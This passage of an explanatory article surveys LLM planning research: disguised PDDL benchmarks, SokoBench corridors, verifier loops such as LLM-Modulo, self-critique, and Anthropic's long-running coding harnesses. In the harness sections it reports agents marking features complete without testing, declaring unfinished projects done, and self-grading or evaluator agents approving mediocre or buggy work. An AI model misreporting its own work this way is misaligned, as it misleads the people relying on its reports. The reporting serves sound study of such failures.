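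Childsnack and Spanner have repetitive solutions, so once a model has found the routine, a larger task mostly requires more rounds of it. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks, a routine that works for any number of blocks and needs almost no search. Sokoban has no such routine, which probably explains part of the models' weakness there.

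Miconic fits this explanation less well. A lift can carry passengers one at a time, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on nine tasks that all three classical planners solved. The domain's largest tasks have up to 470 passengers, and LAMA's longest plan ran to 1,438 actions, so the model may have failed to track who had already travelled. But length alone does not always cause failure, since GPT-5 wrote a valid Miconic plan with 1,729 steps. The leading models fell furthest behind the classical planners in Rovers, where a plan must coordinate up to 29 vehicles. LAMA solved 34 of those tasks, more than twice as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

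### Did the model see through the disguise?

A model may recognise a familiar puzzle from its structure, even if every name is a random string. Corrêa and colleagues looked for this in Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning. The model consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, for example by noticing that the rules described pushing objects around a grid. It never identified the other four domains.

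If recognition accounted for the high score, the model's total should have fallen much less in the domains it recognised. It fell by seven tasks in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the four domains the model recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it did not. The model may have recognised some domains without showing it in its written reasoning, but recall is unlikely to be the main explanation.

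Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more reasoning when the names were random, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Even with ordinary names, the language models needed far more computing resources than the classical planners, which ran on one processor core and typically solved a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. Anyone who already has a PDDL description of a task therefore has little reason to give it to a language model first.

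### SokoBench: failure in an empty corridor

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from reasoning models on much easier puzzles. Each puzzle is a straight Sokoban corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a box in between, so the player only has to keep walking in one direction until the box reaches the goal. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B could solve short corridors, but their accuracy dropped once the solution needed more than about 25 moves and came close to zero in the longest corridors.

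The maps were drawn in text characters, with `#` for a wall and a space for empty floor, and the correct answer was a single direction repeated the right number of times. Monti and colleagues think the models mainly miscounted. If a model has a probability p of losing count at each square, its chance of getting through ℓ squares is roughly

(1 − p)^ℓ

With an error rate of 2% per square, the chance of making no errors is 60% over 25 squares and 13% over 100. Compounding errors can't explain all the results, because GPT-5-mini's accuracy jumped back up at around 50 squares. The researchers suspect memorisation was the cause but could not check.

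A second experiment supports the counting explanation. GPT-5-mini described the corridor in PDDL, and a classical planner found the moves. This improved accuracy only modestly. The planner nearly always received a well-formed task and returned a valid solution to it, but the model's description often gave the corridor the wrong length, which the planner could not correct.

The two studies' results probably differ mainly because PDDL gives each position its own name, so a model can follow a path from one named place to the next without counting identical characters. Corrêa and colleagues saw several valid plans of more than 200 steps. If the models had made errors at 2% of steps, a plan of that length would have been valid less than 2% of the time.

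Two of the models in SokoBench were also smaller than the leading ones in the competition test, but size can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both. Monti and colleagues also capped each answer at 32,768 tokens, and in long corridors the models often hit the cap while repeating the same reasoning. Giving the same models the same corridors in both formats would show how much the text map matters, but neither study did this.

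Monti and colleagues first attributed the failures to possible "inherent architectural limitations". The abstract of the *SokoBench* version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (Monti et al., 2026) instead mentions counting characters and keeping track of a long but simple state. This narrower claim fits the evidence better. It still matters for agents, since a model that misreads a table or a screen can write a flawless plan for the wrong situation.

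### Tasks outside these tests

In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues distinguished two parts of planning: finding out which actions are possible, and putting some of them in order. They expected language models to be better at the first part because their training text contains so much about the world. Competition tasks leave that part out, since the PDDL file supplies every action and relevant fact, and only the plan changes anything. A high score is therefore no evidence that a model on the train errand would look up the fare terms unprompted.

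The tasks also don't reward a proof that no plan exists. Corrêa and colleagues counted only valid plans. A validator can confirm a plan by following one path, but proving that a goal is impossible means ruling out every path. The older models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested rarely recognised an impossible task, and no prompting strategy or agent architecture made much difference.

Telling a model to think about what is reachable does not reliably help either. In a July 2026 study that tested single steps and reachability separately, Huang and colleagues found that such a prompt helped most of the Qwen models on the reachability questions but made all three Gemma models worse.

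Those questions came from *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel et al., 2026), which found that models mostly scored below 65% and struggled even to identify which actions were possible in a given state. This is consistent with models producing valid plans of 200 steps, since a plan needs only one suitable action at each step, not a complete list of possible actions.

Competition rules of this kind also accept plans that are longer than necessary, like GPT-4's six-step solution. Clearing every block onto the table is reliable, but it often wastes moves. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) reports that on complex tasks with several goals, reasoning models came very close to the shortest possible length and clearly outperformed LAMA, even without meaningful names. However, LAMA does not guarantee shortest plans, so the result does not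 show that the models outperform planners that do. Even when a model writes the shortest plan, the user has no proof that it is the shortest.

Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, obtained that proof by giving the language model a different job. In their system, the model writes a *heuristic*, a function h(s) that estimates how many steps remain from state s to the goal. A heuristic is *admissible* if it never overestimates:

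h(s) ≤ h*(s)

where h*(s) is the true number of remaining steps. Suppose a search program has found a plan with 12 steps. If, for every unfinished alternative, the steps taken so far plus the estimate come to at least 12, no alternative can be shorter and the search can stop. One overestimate could make it discard the shortest plan, so the model also has to write a proof that its heuristic is admissible. Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, verifies it.

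A language model can write a heuristic once for a whole domain, and ordinary software then uses it to search for plans. Pereira and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.6 Sol on thirteen domains, ten from the planning competition and three new ones, and it worked for all of them. The test tasks had up to 57 times as many objects as the tasks the model had used to develop its heuristics.

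## LLM-Modulo: having an external program check the plan

An agent can use a validator to check each plan before acting on it, as well as to score plans in a benchmark. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general design in which a language model suggests plans and external programs accept or reject them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's competition results have made the claim that LLMs can't plan out of date, but the design doesn't depend on that claim. Even if 90% of a model's plans are valid, the user still has to find out whether a particular plan is one of the other 10%.

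### The loop

LLM-Modulo works in rounds:

1. The harness gives the model the task, and the model writes a complete plan.
2. A set of *critics* examines the plan, each testing one kind of requirement. If a critic needs a special format such as PDDL, a language model converts the plan first.
3. If the critics accept the plan, the system returns it to the user or passes it to the executor.
4. Otherwise, a controller combines their complaints into a new prompt, called a *backprompt*, and the model tries again. The system gives up after a fixed number of rounds.

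*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) applies this loop to travel planning. In one run, GPT-4o mini had to plan a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for $1,400. The critics found that its first plan booked a room for less than the minimum stay and included a breakfast on the third day that was not in the supplied data. The backprompt contained the old plan, followed by both errors and an instruction to correct them.

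Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish critics for correctness from critics for style. Correctness critics test whether each action is possible, whether the times fit together, and whether the plan stays within its resources. VAL can do this for a PDDL task. Style critics judge vaguer qualities, such as whether the plan suits the user's preferences. A language model can serve as a style critic, but its verdicts aren't guaranteed to be correct, so it can't replace a correctness critic. The system returns a plan only after every correctness critic accepts it, so a poor style critic can't cause it to return an impossible itinerary, though it may return one the user dislikes.

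In this design, an expert checks the description of the possible actions once for each domain, and the user clarifies each request at the start. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the rounds of drafting and checking because reading every draft would take too long, and because a person who keeps prompting until the plan looks right may supply the answer without noticing.

### Sound and unsound checkers

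A *sound verifier* never accepts an invalid plan. Suppose that each proposal is valid with probability v, that the tries are independent, and that the verifier accepts every valid plan. The probability that all k tries fail is (1 − v)^k, so the system finds a valid plan with probability

1 − (1 − v)^k

With v = 0.3, a single try succeeds 30% of the time, and at least one of five tries succeeds 83% of the time. In the remaining 17% of cases, the system returns no plan, which is usually much safer than returning a bad one.

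Now suppose that the checker accepts every valid plan but also a fraction f of invalid ones. Out of 100 proposals with v = 0.3, it accepts the 30 valid plans. If f = 0.2, it also accepts 14 of the 70 invalid ones, so only 30 of the 44 accepted plans, or 68%, are valid. In general, an accepted plan is valid with probability

v / (v + (1 − v)f)

The number of tries doesn't appear in this formula. More tries make it more likely that the checker will accept a plan, but an accepted plan is still valid only 68% of the time. The table shows the possible outcomes for v = 0.3.

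| Arrangement | Valid plan | Invalid plan | No plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker, one try | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| Sound checker, up to five tries | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Checker with f = 0.2, up to five tries | 64% | 30% | 6% |

A better planner makes the checker's mistakes matter less. If v rises to 0.9 and f stays at 0.2, an accepted plan is valid 98% of the time.

### Results with older models

In early tests, LLM-Modulo improved results greatly, but they still fell well short of what the formula predicted. Kambhampati and colleagues report that with feedback from VAL, GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld tasks within 15 rounds and 70% of delivery tasks. It solved only about 10% of Blocksworld tasks with misleading names, because it hardly ever proposed a valid plan. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark of travel requests, GPT-3.5 Turbo's best success rate with other prompting methods was 0.7%, and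 ten rounds of LLM-Modulo raised it about sixfold.

Gundawar and colleagues later tested three models on TravelPlanner and on three scheduling tasks from another benchmark, Natural Plan. The table gives success rates as percentages, first with a single prompt and then with up to ten rounds.

| Task | GPT-4o mini: alone | In loop | GPT-4o: alone | In loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: alone | In loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
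| TravelPlanner | 2.8 | 15.0 | 8.3 | 23.9 | 4.4 | 25.0 |
| Trips between cities | 6.2 | 12.1 | 3.4 | 40.0 | 39.4 | 47.0 |
| Meetings around a city | 32.8 | 51.9 | 49.1 | 59.8 | 57.1 | 69.5 |
| Calendar scheduling | 36.9 | 61.6 | 56.1 | 83.3 | 72.9 | 88.8 |

On calendar scheduling, GPT-4o mini started with a success rate of 36.9%. At that rate, at least one of ten independent tries would succeed 99% of the time, but the loop raised the success rate to only 61.6%.

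One reason is that tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 60% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the other half. Its average is 30%, as in the example above, but five tries will solve only 49% of the tasks instead of 83%, and no number of tries will solve more than half.

The model may also keep making similar proposals. Gundawar and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, which makes their output as predictable as possible. Asking GPT-4o mini for several solutions in each round raised its success rate on calendar scheduling to 87.4%, although part of that increase must come from having more proposals to check. In another experiment, they deleted rejected hotel rooms from the travel data so the models couldn't choose them again. This raised GPT-4o's success rate from 21.1% to 36.1% but barely helped GPT-4o mini.

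Feedback can make the next try better than the last, so the tries are no longer independent. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, varied what VAL's feedback contained. GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 Blocksworld tasks when told only that a plan was invalid, 43 when also told the first error, and 43 when told every error. The six-task difference could be chance, but Gundawar and colleagues saw the same pattern in calendar scheduling, which suggests that naming one error is enough.

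Reasoning models fit into the same loop and propose better plans. In their 2024 study of o1, Valmeekam and colleagues found that adding external verifiers improved its results and guaranteed that the plans it returned were correct. They also argued that a cheaper model in a loop could sometimes match o1 for less money.

### Models checking their own plans

Asking the model to check its own plan is much easier than building a verifier. In the 2023 study, Valmeekam and colleagues had GPT-4 both write and check plans for 100 Blocksworld tasks. It solved 40 with a single prompt, 55 when it criticised its own plans for up to 15 rounds, and 88 when VAL checked them instead. As its own checker, GPT-4 accepted 92 plans, of which 38 were invalid, so an approved plan had a 59% chance of working.

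GPT-4 accepted 38 of the 45 invalid final plans, which the researchers reported as a false acceptance rate of 84%. Samani and Atkeson (2026) use this figure in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* to consider when a check is worthwhile. They calculate that 100 checks would prevent only seven invalid executions and wrongly reject one valid plan. Checking is worthwhile only if the benefit of preventing those seven executions outweighs the effort of checking and the loss of the valid plan.

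But the 84% probably exaggerates how often GPT-4 accepted an invalid plan. Each run stopped once GPT-4 accepted a plan, and the researchers counted only the final plan from each run, so most of the plans GPT-4 rejected are missing. At an average of 3.48 rounds, the runs produced about 348 plans, and GPT-4 must have rejected about 256 of them. If nearly all the rejected plans were invalid, GPT-4 accepted roughly 13% of the invalid plans.

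A verifier that passes even 13% of invalid plans is dangerous in a loop. On a task the model can't solve, every round gives another invalid plan a chance to pass. After 15 rounds, the probability that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.87¹⁵, or 88%. The loop can then return a wrong plan, whereas with a sound verifier it would return no plan, however many rounds it ran.

Later research found much better results from self-critique. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro with up to ten rounds of self-critique. The table shows the percentage of valid plans.

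| Tasks | No critique | Self-critique | Checked by validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 85.5 | 91.5 |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
| Blocksworld, misleading names | 22.3 | 35.2 | 37.3 |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Logistics, harder tasks | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |

A majority vote over five critiques raised the first self-critique result to 89.3%, close to the result with the validator. False acceptances were still the most common error.

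Most of the improvement came from the prompt, which contained the formal rules and instructions to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, test them, and write out the resulting state. With this prompt, success on a separate set of 1,000 Blocksworld tasks rose from 55.7% to 79.5%. With a prompt to verify the plan simply by reasoning about it, success rose only from 56.1% to 57.5%. Self-critique helped when the model checked the plan the way a validator would. This may also be why a checklist of common errors helped the models that Sun and colleagues tested on whole plans.

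Gemini 1.5 Pro is not a reasoning model. Reasoning models can do much of this checking before they answer, so they may be better critics but have less to gain from a separate critique. A test of GPT-5-mini as a judge suggests that their verdicts can still be inconsistent. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini judge the same plans three times against reference answers. The highest and lowest success rates for GPT-5.4's unaided plans differed by 6.8 percentage points on average, and by 12 points on one task. A program like VAL would give the same verdict every time, though GPT-5-mini was comparing plans with references, not checking their preconditions.

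### Letting a classical planner find the plan

In LLM-Modulo, the language model searches for the plan and a program checks it. *LLM+P* (2023) gives the search to a classical planner instead. The model translates the task into PDDL, the planner solves it, and the system translates the solution back into ordinary language. On a set of robot planning problems, LLM+P produced optimal plans for most tasks, while language models alone usually failed to produce even a workable plan.

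Kambhampati and colleagues thought a language model should do more than translate tasks for a classical planner. Such a planner accepts only tasks that its notation can express, and its search may take too long. Critics are easier to combine, since a designer can add one to check the budget and another to check the timetable without building a planner that handles both.

La Malfa and colleagues put the translation itself in a loop. A language model acting as an orchestrator turns the request into a structured list of goals and constraints, then writes two PDDL files, one for the possible actions and one for the particular task. After a classical planner attempts the task, the orchestrator reads the error messages and chooses a specialised agent to repair the files, such as one that fixes syntax or one that looks for missing constraints. The table compares two models with and without this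 system, as percentages averaged over three runs of 50 problems.

| Task | GPT-5.4: alone | With planner | Gemini 3 Flash: alone | With planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Blocksworld, disguised names | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Logistics, disguised names | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9 | 85.3 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
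| Meetings around a city | 85.3 | 81.3 | 84.4 | 84.0 |
| Trips between cities | 5.3 | 3.3 | 98.4 | 98.0 |

The planner greatly improved GPT-5.4's results on the first four tasks but made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Flash, which had little room to improve. GPT-5.4's unaided scores are suspiciously low, averaging 28% on those four tasks, compared with 76.6% for the smaller GPT-5-mini. A setting that limited GPT-5.4's written reasoning could explain this. If so, the table overstates how much a frontier model needs the planner.

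The trip results show a weakness of translation. In the benchmark's reference answers, a travel day counts as a day in both cities. La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only toward the departure city. A classical planner can't correct such a misreading, as with the corridor lengths in SokoBench.

Translation can lower a capable model's success rate. In Sokoban corridors of 90 to 100 squares, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 78% of the time alone and 20% with the planner. But GPT-5-mini improved with the planner, from about 13% to 34%.

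### Writing a solver once

LLM-Modulo and LLM+P both call a language model for every new task. *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) argues for using the model earlier, to write a program that solves a family of problems. Developers can verify the program and then run it with little or no further use of the model.

A Blocksworld solver, for example, could be a short program that follows the routine Gemini 3.1 Pro often used, which starts by moving every block onto the table. Under the earlier assumptions, with v = 0.3, LLM-Modulo needs about 3.3 proposals (1/0.3) on average to find a valid plan, or about 3,300 proposals for 1,000 tasks. A generated solver would need the model only during development.

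Katz and colleagues describe earlier methods, in which the model wrote a plan directly or worked with a limited external search, as unsound and incomplete. A sound verifier makes LLM-Modulo sound, but the method remains incomplete because the model may never propose a valid plan even if one exists. A generated solver is not necessarily better, because it may pass every test during development and still fail on a new problem, unless someone proves that it works, as the LeanPlan researchers did for one property of their heuristics. Running VAL on each plan the solver produces would catch invalid ones with little extra computation.

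This approach suits a company that solves the same kind of delivery problem every morning. It is less useful for a general assistant, which would need a separate solver for each kind of request, such as planning a wedding, completing a tax form or getting a boiler repaired.

### Training the model to follow constraints

A fourth approach tries to make the model's own proposals better. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, trained models by reinforcement learning with the reward

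R = R_task + αR_CA

R_task is 1 if the plan succeeds and 0 if it fails. R_CA measures how much the constraints in the prompt affect the model's output:

R_CA = D_KL[π(y | x) ‖ π(y | x without constraints)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the plan, and π gives the model's probabilities. D_KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Suppose a user asks for a trip without driving. If the model's probabilities stay the same when the harness deletes that condition, the model has ignored it, and R_CA is zero. The researchers set the weight α to 0.001.

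Their main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The table gives its success rates as percentages before training, after training with R_task alone, and after training with both terms.

| Benchmark | Untrained | R_task only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 31.2 | 73.8 | 77.2 |
| TravelPlanner | 2.2 | 45.0 | 56.1 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning, but the new term added 11 points on TravelPlanner. That gain makes sense because the constraints change with every request. Qi and colleagues point out that the trained model also beat o1-preview (10.0%) and DeepSeek-R1 (12.2%) on TravelPlanner. But neither model had this training, so the comparison shows the value of practising on the benchmark more than that of CARL.

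R_CA rewards a model for responding to a constraint, even if it violates the constraint, so a model that always did the opposite of what the user asked would also score highly. R_task has to prevent this, and calculating R_task requires a way to tell whether a plan succeeded. CARL therefore still needs a checker, but only during training. The trained model's plans are not guaranteed to be valid, and 44% of its travel plans still failed. An external verifier could catch those failures, and CARL's training would give the verifier more valid plans to accept.

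### Tasks without a formal model

Most real tasks don't come with a PDDL file or a complete list of rules. Bohnet and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume a perfect checker for most planning tasks of interest. Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, say that systems with external feedback often need a lot of computation and careful design. They propose a prompting method that doesn't use external feedback.

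The evidence for LLM-Modulo doesn't fully answer this objection. In their main travel and scheduling tests, Gundawar and colleagues used the benchmarks' own scoring code as the critics, so the model got feedback from the same rules that determined its final score. A travel company would have to write those rules itself. Self-critique also avoids this problem less fully than it seems to. Bohnet and colleagues tested it on tasks with exact rules, and its success rate fell from 79.5% to 74.4% when they left those rules out of the critique prompt. Most of the benefit remained, but the model still had the full rules when it wrote the plan.

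One reply is that language models can help build the missing checker. Gundawar and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to write critics for TravelPlanner, and after minor corrections, such as syntax fixes, these worked as well as the originals. A person would still have to review them for misunderstandings, like the one about travel days. Even professionally written checkers contain such mistakes. Gundawar and colleagues had to correct the calendar benchmark, which accepted only one answer to each problem even when several were valid.

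Users can also supply the rules. *VeriPlan* (2025) lets them define constraints for a *model checker*, a program that tests whether a plan can violate a formal rule. Participants in a user study rated the language model's performance and reliability higher with VeriPlan, but their ratings don't measure how many plans were correct. Some preferences are hard to write as strict rules. *U-Define* (2026), which covers both hard and soft constraints, describes combining formal correctness with enough flexibility for real users as an open problem.

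Checks can be useful even if they cover only part of a task. Kambhampati and colleagues compare LLM-Modulo to NASA mission planning, where each specialist can say only that they have no objection from their own point of view. For the train errand, a program could check that the train leaves Paris for London on Friday, the fare is refundable, and the calendar entry has the right time. Such a program would have rejected the €79 ticket.

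But if the agent had run only the first search, as in the LLMCompiler example, the same program might accept the €140 ticket. More rounds of checking wouldn't find the cheaper ticket unless the agent searched again. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (2026) distinguishes checking a plan from finding missing information. A critic can find that a schedule exceeds a capacity limit without opening another record, but if the records omit a provider, someone has to retrieve the missing information.

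Software is easier to check than most work because a coding agent can run its program and see whether the tests pass. Kambhampati and colleagues classify such tests as correctness critics. But tests cover only what their writers thought of, so developers also use language models to evaluate what the tests miss, which risks approving faulty code.

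## Anthropic's coding harness: keeping to a plan for hours

A coding agent that works for several hours produces more text than fits in one context window. In the minimal agent loop, the goal and the plan are part of that text, so the harness has to preserve them when the window fills up. Anthropic has published two engineering reports on harnesses for such long projects, in November 2025 and March 2026. Both are the company's accounts of its own models.

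### A task list outside the conversation

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares a long project to one staffed by engineers working in shifts, each of whom arrives with no memory of the previous shift. For an agent, each shift is a *session* with its own context window. A summary with the same title lists what went wrong without a special harness. Agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through, leaving broken code with no explanation. Agents in later sessions saw that part of the application existed and declared the project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them from end to end.

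Anthropic's harness begins with an *initialiser agent*, which prepares the project but writes none of the application. In one example, the goal was to build a copy of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. According to Maxim AI's *The Discipline Layer*, the initialiser listed more than 200 features in JSON, a structured text format, and marked all of them as failing. SkillsMP, a site that shares instructions for agents, has a reusable version of the harness that keeps its records in these places:

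| Record | Contents | What a new session can learn |
|---|---|---|
| `feature_list.json` | Every required feature | What is left to do |
| `claude-progress.txt` | A log of the sessions so far | What earlier sessions did |
| Git history | Each saved version of the code, with a description | What changed, and which version to go back to |
| `init.sh` | Commands that set up the project | How to start working |

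In every later session, a *coding agent* reads the progress file and the Git history, runs basic tests to check that the application still works, and picks one feature. It builds the feature, tests it from end to end, saves the code in Git with a description, and updates the progress file. For the tests, the agent could operate the application in a web browser through a tool such as Puppeteer, according to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025).

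The feature list resembles the goal of a PDDL task more than a plan. It states what must be true at the end, and the agent works out its actions in each session. The list also gives the agent a better reason to stop than an impression that the application is finished. But the coding agent updates the list itself, so if it marks a broken feature as passing, it has little reason to recheck that feature in later sessions.

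### Compaction, context resets and files

The harness can also keep a single session going through compaction, which means replacing older messages with a summary. BestHub's *Context Window Strategies in Agent Harnesses* describes how this works in Pi, an open-source harness. Pi starts compaction when fewer than 16,384 tokens of the context window remain, or at about 183,600 tokens in a 200,000-token window. A language model summarises the older history, and Pi puts the summary before the most recent 20,000 or so tokens, which it leaves unchanged.

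A *context reset* clears the context window and starts a new agent with a written handoff from the old one. Anthropic's November harness does this between sessions. Each method can lose different information.

| Method | What the model receives next | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction | A summary and the latest messages | Details missing from the summary |
| Context reset | Instructions and the handoff | Anything the last agent did not write down |
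| Task list in a file | The list, when the agent reads it | The reasons behind earlier decisions; accuracy, if nobody updates the list |
| Removing old tool outputs | The history with short markers in place of those outputs | The outputs, unless the harness keeps copies |

In the train errand, a summary might include the cheap Friday train the agent had found but omit the requirement that the fare be refundable. A file containing the user's original request would still include that requirement, but the agent would have to reread the file before booking.

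Anthropic also used resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early when it seemed to be approaching its context limit, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction alone did not solve this, because the same session continued with a shortened history. Resets solved it, but they made the harness more complicated and added time and tokens to every run.

### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

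In the second report, *Harness design for long-running application development*, Rajasekaran (2026) divided the work among three agents. All three are Claude models with different instructions, and they communicate by reading and writing files.

The *planner* receives a request of one to four sentences and expands it into a full product specification. Anthropic told it to be ambitious about features but to avoid detailed technical instructions, because mistakes in them would spread to everything built on them. The *generator* writes the application in *sprints*, taking one feature at a time from the specification. The *evaluator* tests the result.

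Before writing code for each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree on a *sprint contract*, which makes a broad specification testable. In one project, the contract for a single sprint had 27 criteria.

After the sprint, the evaluator opens the running application through Playwright, a tool for controlling a browser. It clicks through the features as a user would and checks the database and the program's internal interfaces. It grades product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below its threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a list of problems to fix.

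Anthropic separated the generator from the evaluator because agents that graded their own work tended to praise it, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The separate evaluator was also too lenient in early runs. It found real problems, but its output called them unimportant and approved the work. It also tested only the obvious cases. Rajasekaran read its logs for judgements he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions over several rounds. He found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

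Even after this tuning, the evaluator missed some bugs, so it is not a sound verifier like those in LLM-Modulo. But unlike the critic that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested, it has tools, so it can press a button and detect that nothing happens.

Judging visual design is harder because there is no test to pass. In a separate experiment on web pages, Rajasekaran gave the generator and the evaluator four written criteria and ran 5 to 15 rounds of criticism and revision, which took up to four hours. The scores generally improved, but he regularly preferred a page from the middle of the run to the last one. The wording of the criteria also affected the designs. When he wrote that the best designs were "museum quality", the pages started to look alike.

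### Running times and costs

Rajasekaran compared the three-agent harness with a single agent by asking each to build a program for making retro video games. He later used a simplified harness to build a digital audio workstation, a program for composing and mixing music. The table takes its figure for the music program from Anthropic's report and its figures for the game maker from *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, an account of that report.

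| Project | Arrangement | Model | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game maker | One agent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 minutes | $9 |
| Game maker | Three agents, with sprints | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 hours | $200 |
| Music program | Three agents, without sprints | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 hours | $124 |

The single agent's game maker looked reasonable, but the games did not work because the characters did not respond to the controls. With the full harness, the planner turned the same sentence into a plan for 16 features, including sound effects and tools for generating artwork, over ten sprints. Rajasekaran could play the resulting game, although his character overlapped with a platform, and a wall blocked the way through the level.

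This comparison doesn't show how much the three roles contributed, because the full harness cost about 22 times as much as the single agent, and Rajasekaran reports no result for a single agent with a similar budget and instructions to keep testing. He also built the harness and judged the results himself, and he describes only this one request in detail. The broken controls do suggest that the tests were valuable, since the single agent delivered a game maker whose central feature did not work.

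The evaluator also found serious omissions in the music program. Users could not drag clips along the timeline, and at the second review, after one round of repairs, the record button still switched on and off without recording anything. The finished program had a working mixer and arrangement view, and Rajasekaran used its built-in agent to compose a short piece. Claude cannot hear, so the evaluator could not judge how the music sounded.

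### Parts that stronger models made unnecessary

Each part of a harness reflects an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and a new model can make that assumption wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped finishing early, so Rajasekaran removed the context resets and ran the agents in one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* later cited this as an example of a harness going out of date.

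His first attempt at a much simpler harness did not match the original, and he could not tell which of the missing parts had mattered, so he switched to removing one part at a time. With Claude Opus 4.6, he dropped the sprints, and the generator still worked coherently on the music program for over two hours. The evaluator tested the application at the end of a build instead of after every sprint. He kept the planner because without one the generator started building immediately and produced an application with fewer features.

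The evaluator was worth its cost for features at the limit of the model's ability. Opus 4.6 could do more without help, and for that work the evaluator only added expense. The limit has probably moved again, since developers now have newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, which *CTXAgent* (2026) uses in its comparison of coding harnesses.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a controlled experiment outside Anthropic, found a similar pattern. The researchers built a harness in which they could change planning, tools and context handling separately, and tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model on two coding benchmarks. When planning was on, the model wrote a plan before acting and updated it through a tool. The harness stored the plan outside the history and added it to the input on every turn, so compaction could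 not remove it.

For the weaker models, the plan raised both the success rate and the cost, because the agents kept going long enough to try changing the code. The stronger models succeeded about as often without it. For them, the plan mainly saved money by preventing unnecessary checks after an edit. Turning planning off removed only this stored plan and its instructions, so the models could still plan in their ordinary reasoning.

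Fan and colleagues also compared ways of shortening the history in context windows of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Shortening helped most in small windows, mainly because runs without it ended in an error when the window overflowed. The most efficient method removed old tool outputs first and summarised only if that was not enough. Storing the removed outputs so that the models could retrieve them did not improve accuracy, because the models rarely did so.

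### Does a plan in the context still affect the model?

A model may stop using a plan that is still in its context window. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked for this inside the model because behaviour can be ambiguous. An agent that goes to the sink may be following its plan or reacting to the dirty pan it has just picked up.

They ran Llama-3.1-70B as a ReAct agent on 80 tasks in ALFWorld, the household text game. Before the second action, a message asked the agent for a step-by-step plan, which then stayed in the history. The researchers replayed the same actions and observations to the model, but left out the request for a plan and the answer. Before each action, they recorded the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that its layers compute while processing the input. They measured the difference between the two versions as

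contrast = 1 − cos(h_A, h_B)

where h_A is the hidden state with the plan in the history and h_B is the hidden state without it. The contrast is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Averaged over 15 layers, it was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second, a 4.1-fold drop. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B had a 5.6-fold drop on 20 tasks.

The model did not necessarily forget its plan after one step. Suppose the plan is to look for a mug in the cabinet, and the agent writes "I'll check the cabinet for the mug" before its first action. The replay includes that sentence, so by the second action the version without the plan contains part of the plan. The two histories also differ in length, and an extra message may matter less as more text follows it, whatever it contains. Mehta and Datta acknowledge both problems but did not test filler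 text of the same length, which would have helped to separate the effect of the plan's content from the effect of its length.

The result is weak evidence about current models. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and is not a reasoning model. In a small test with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, the contrast grew over time to about 0.13. The tasks were also short text games, whereas Anthropic's projects involved hours of coding.

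A second experiment removed text from the context. The researchers ran Llama-3.1-70B 150 times under each of four conditions, keeping the system's instructions in all four.

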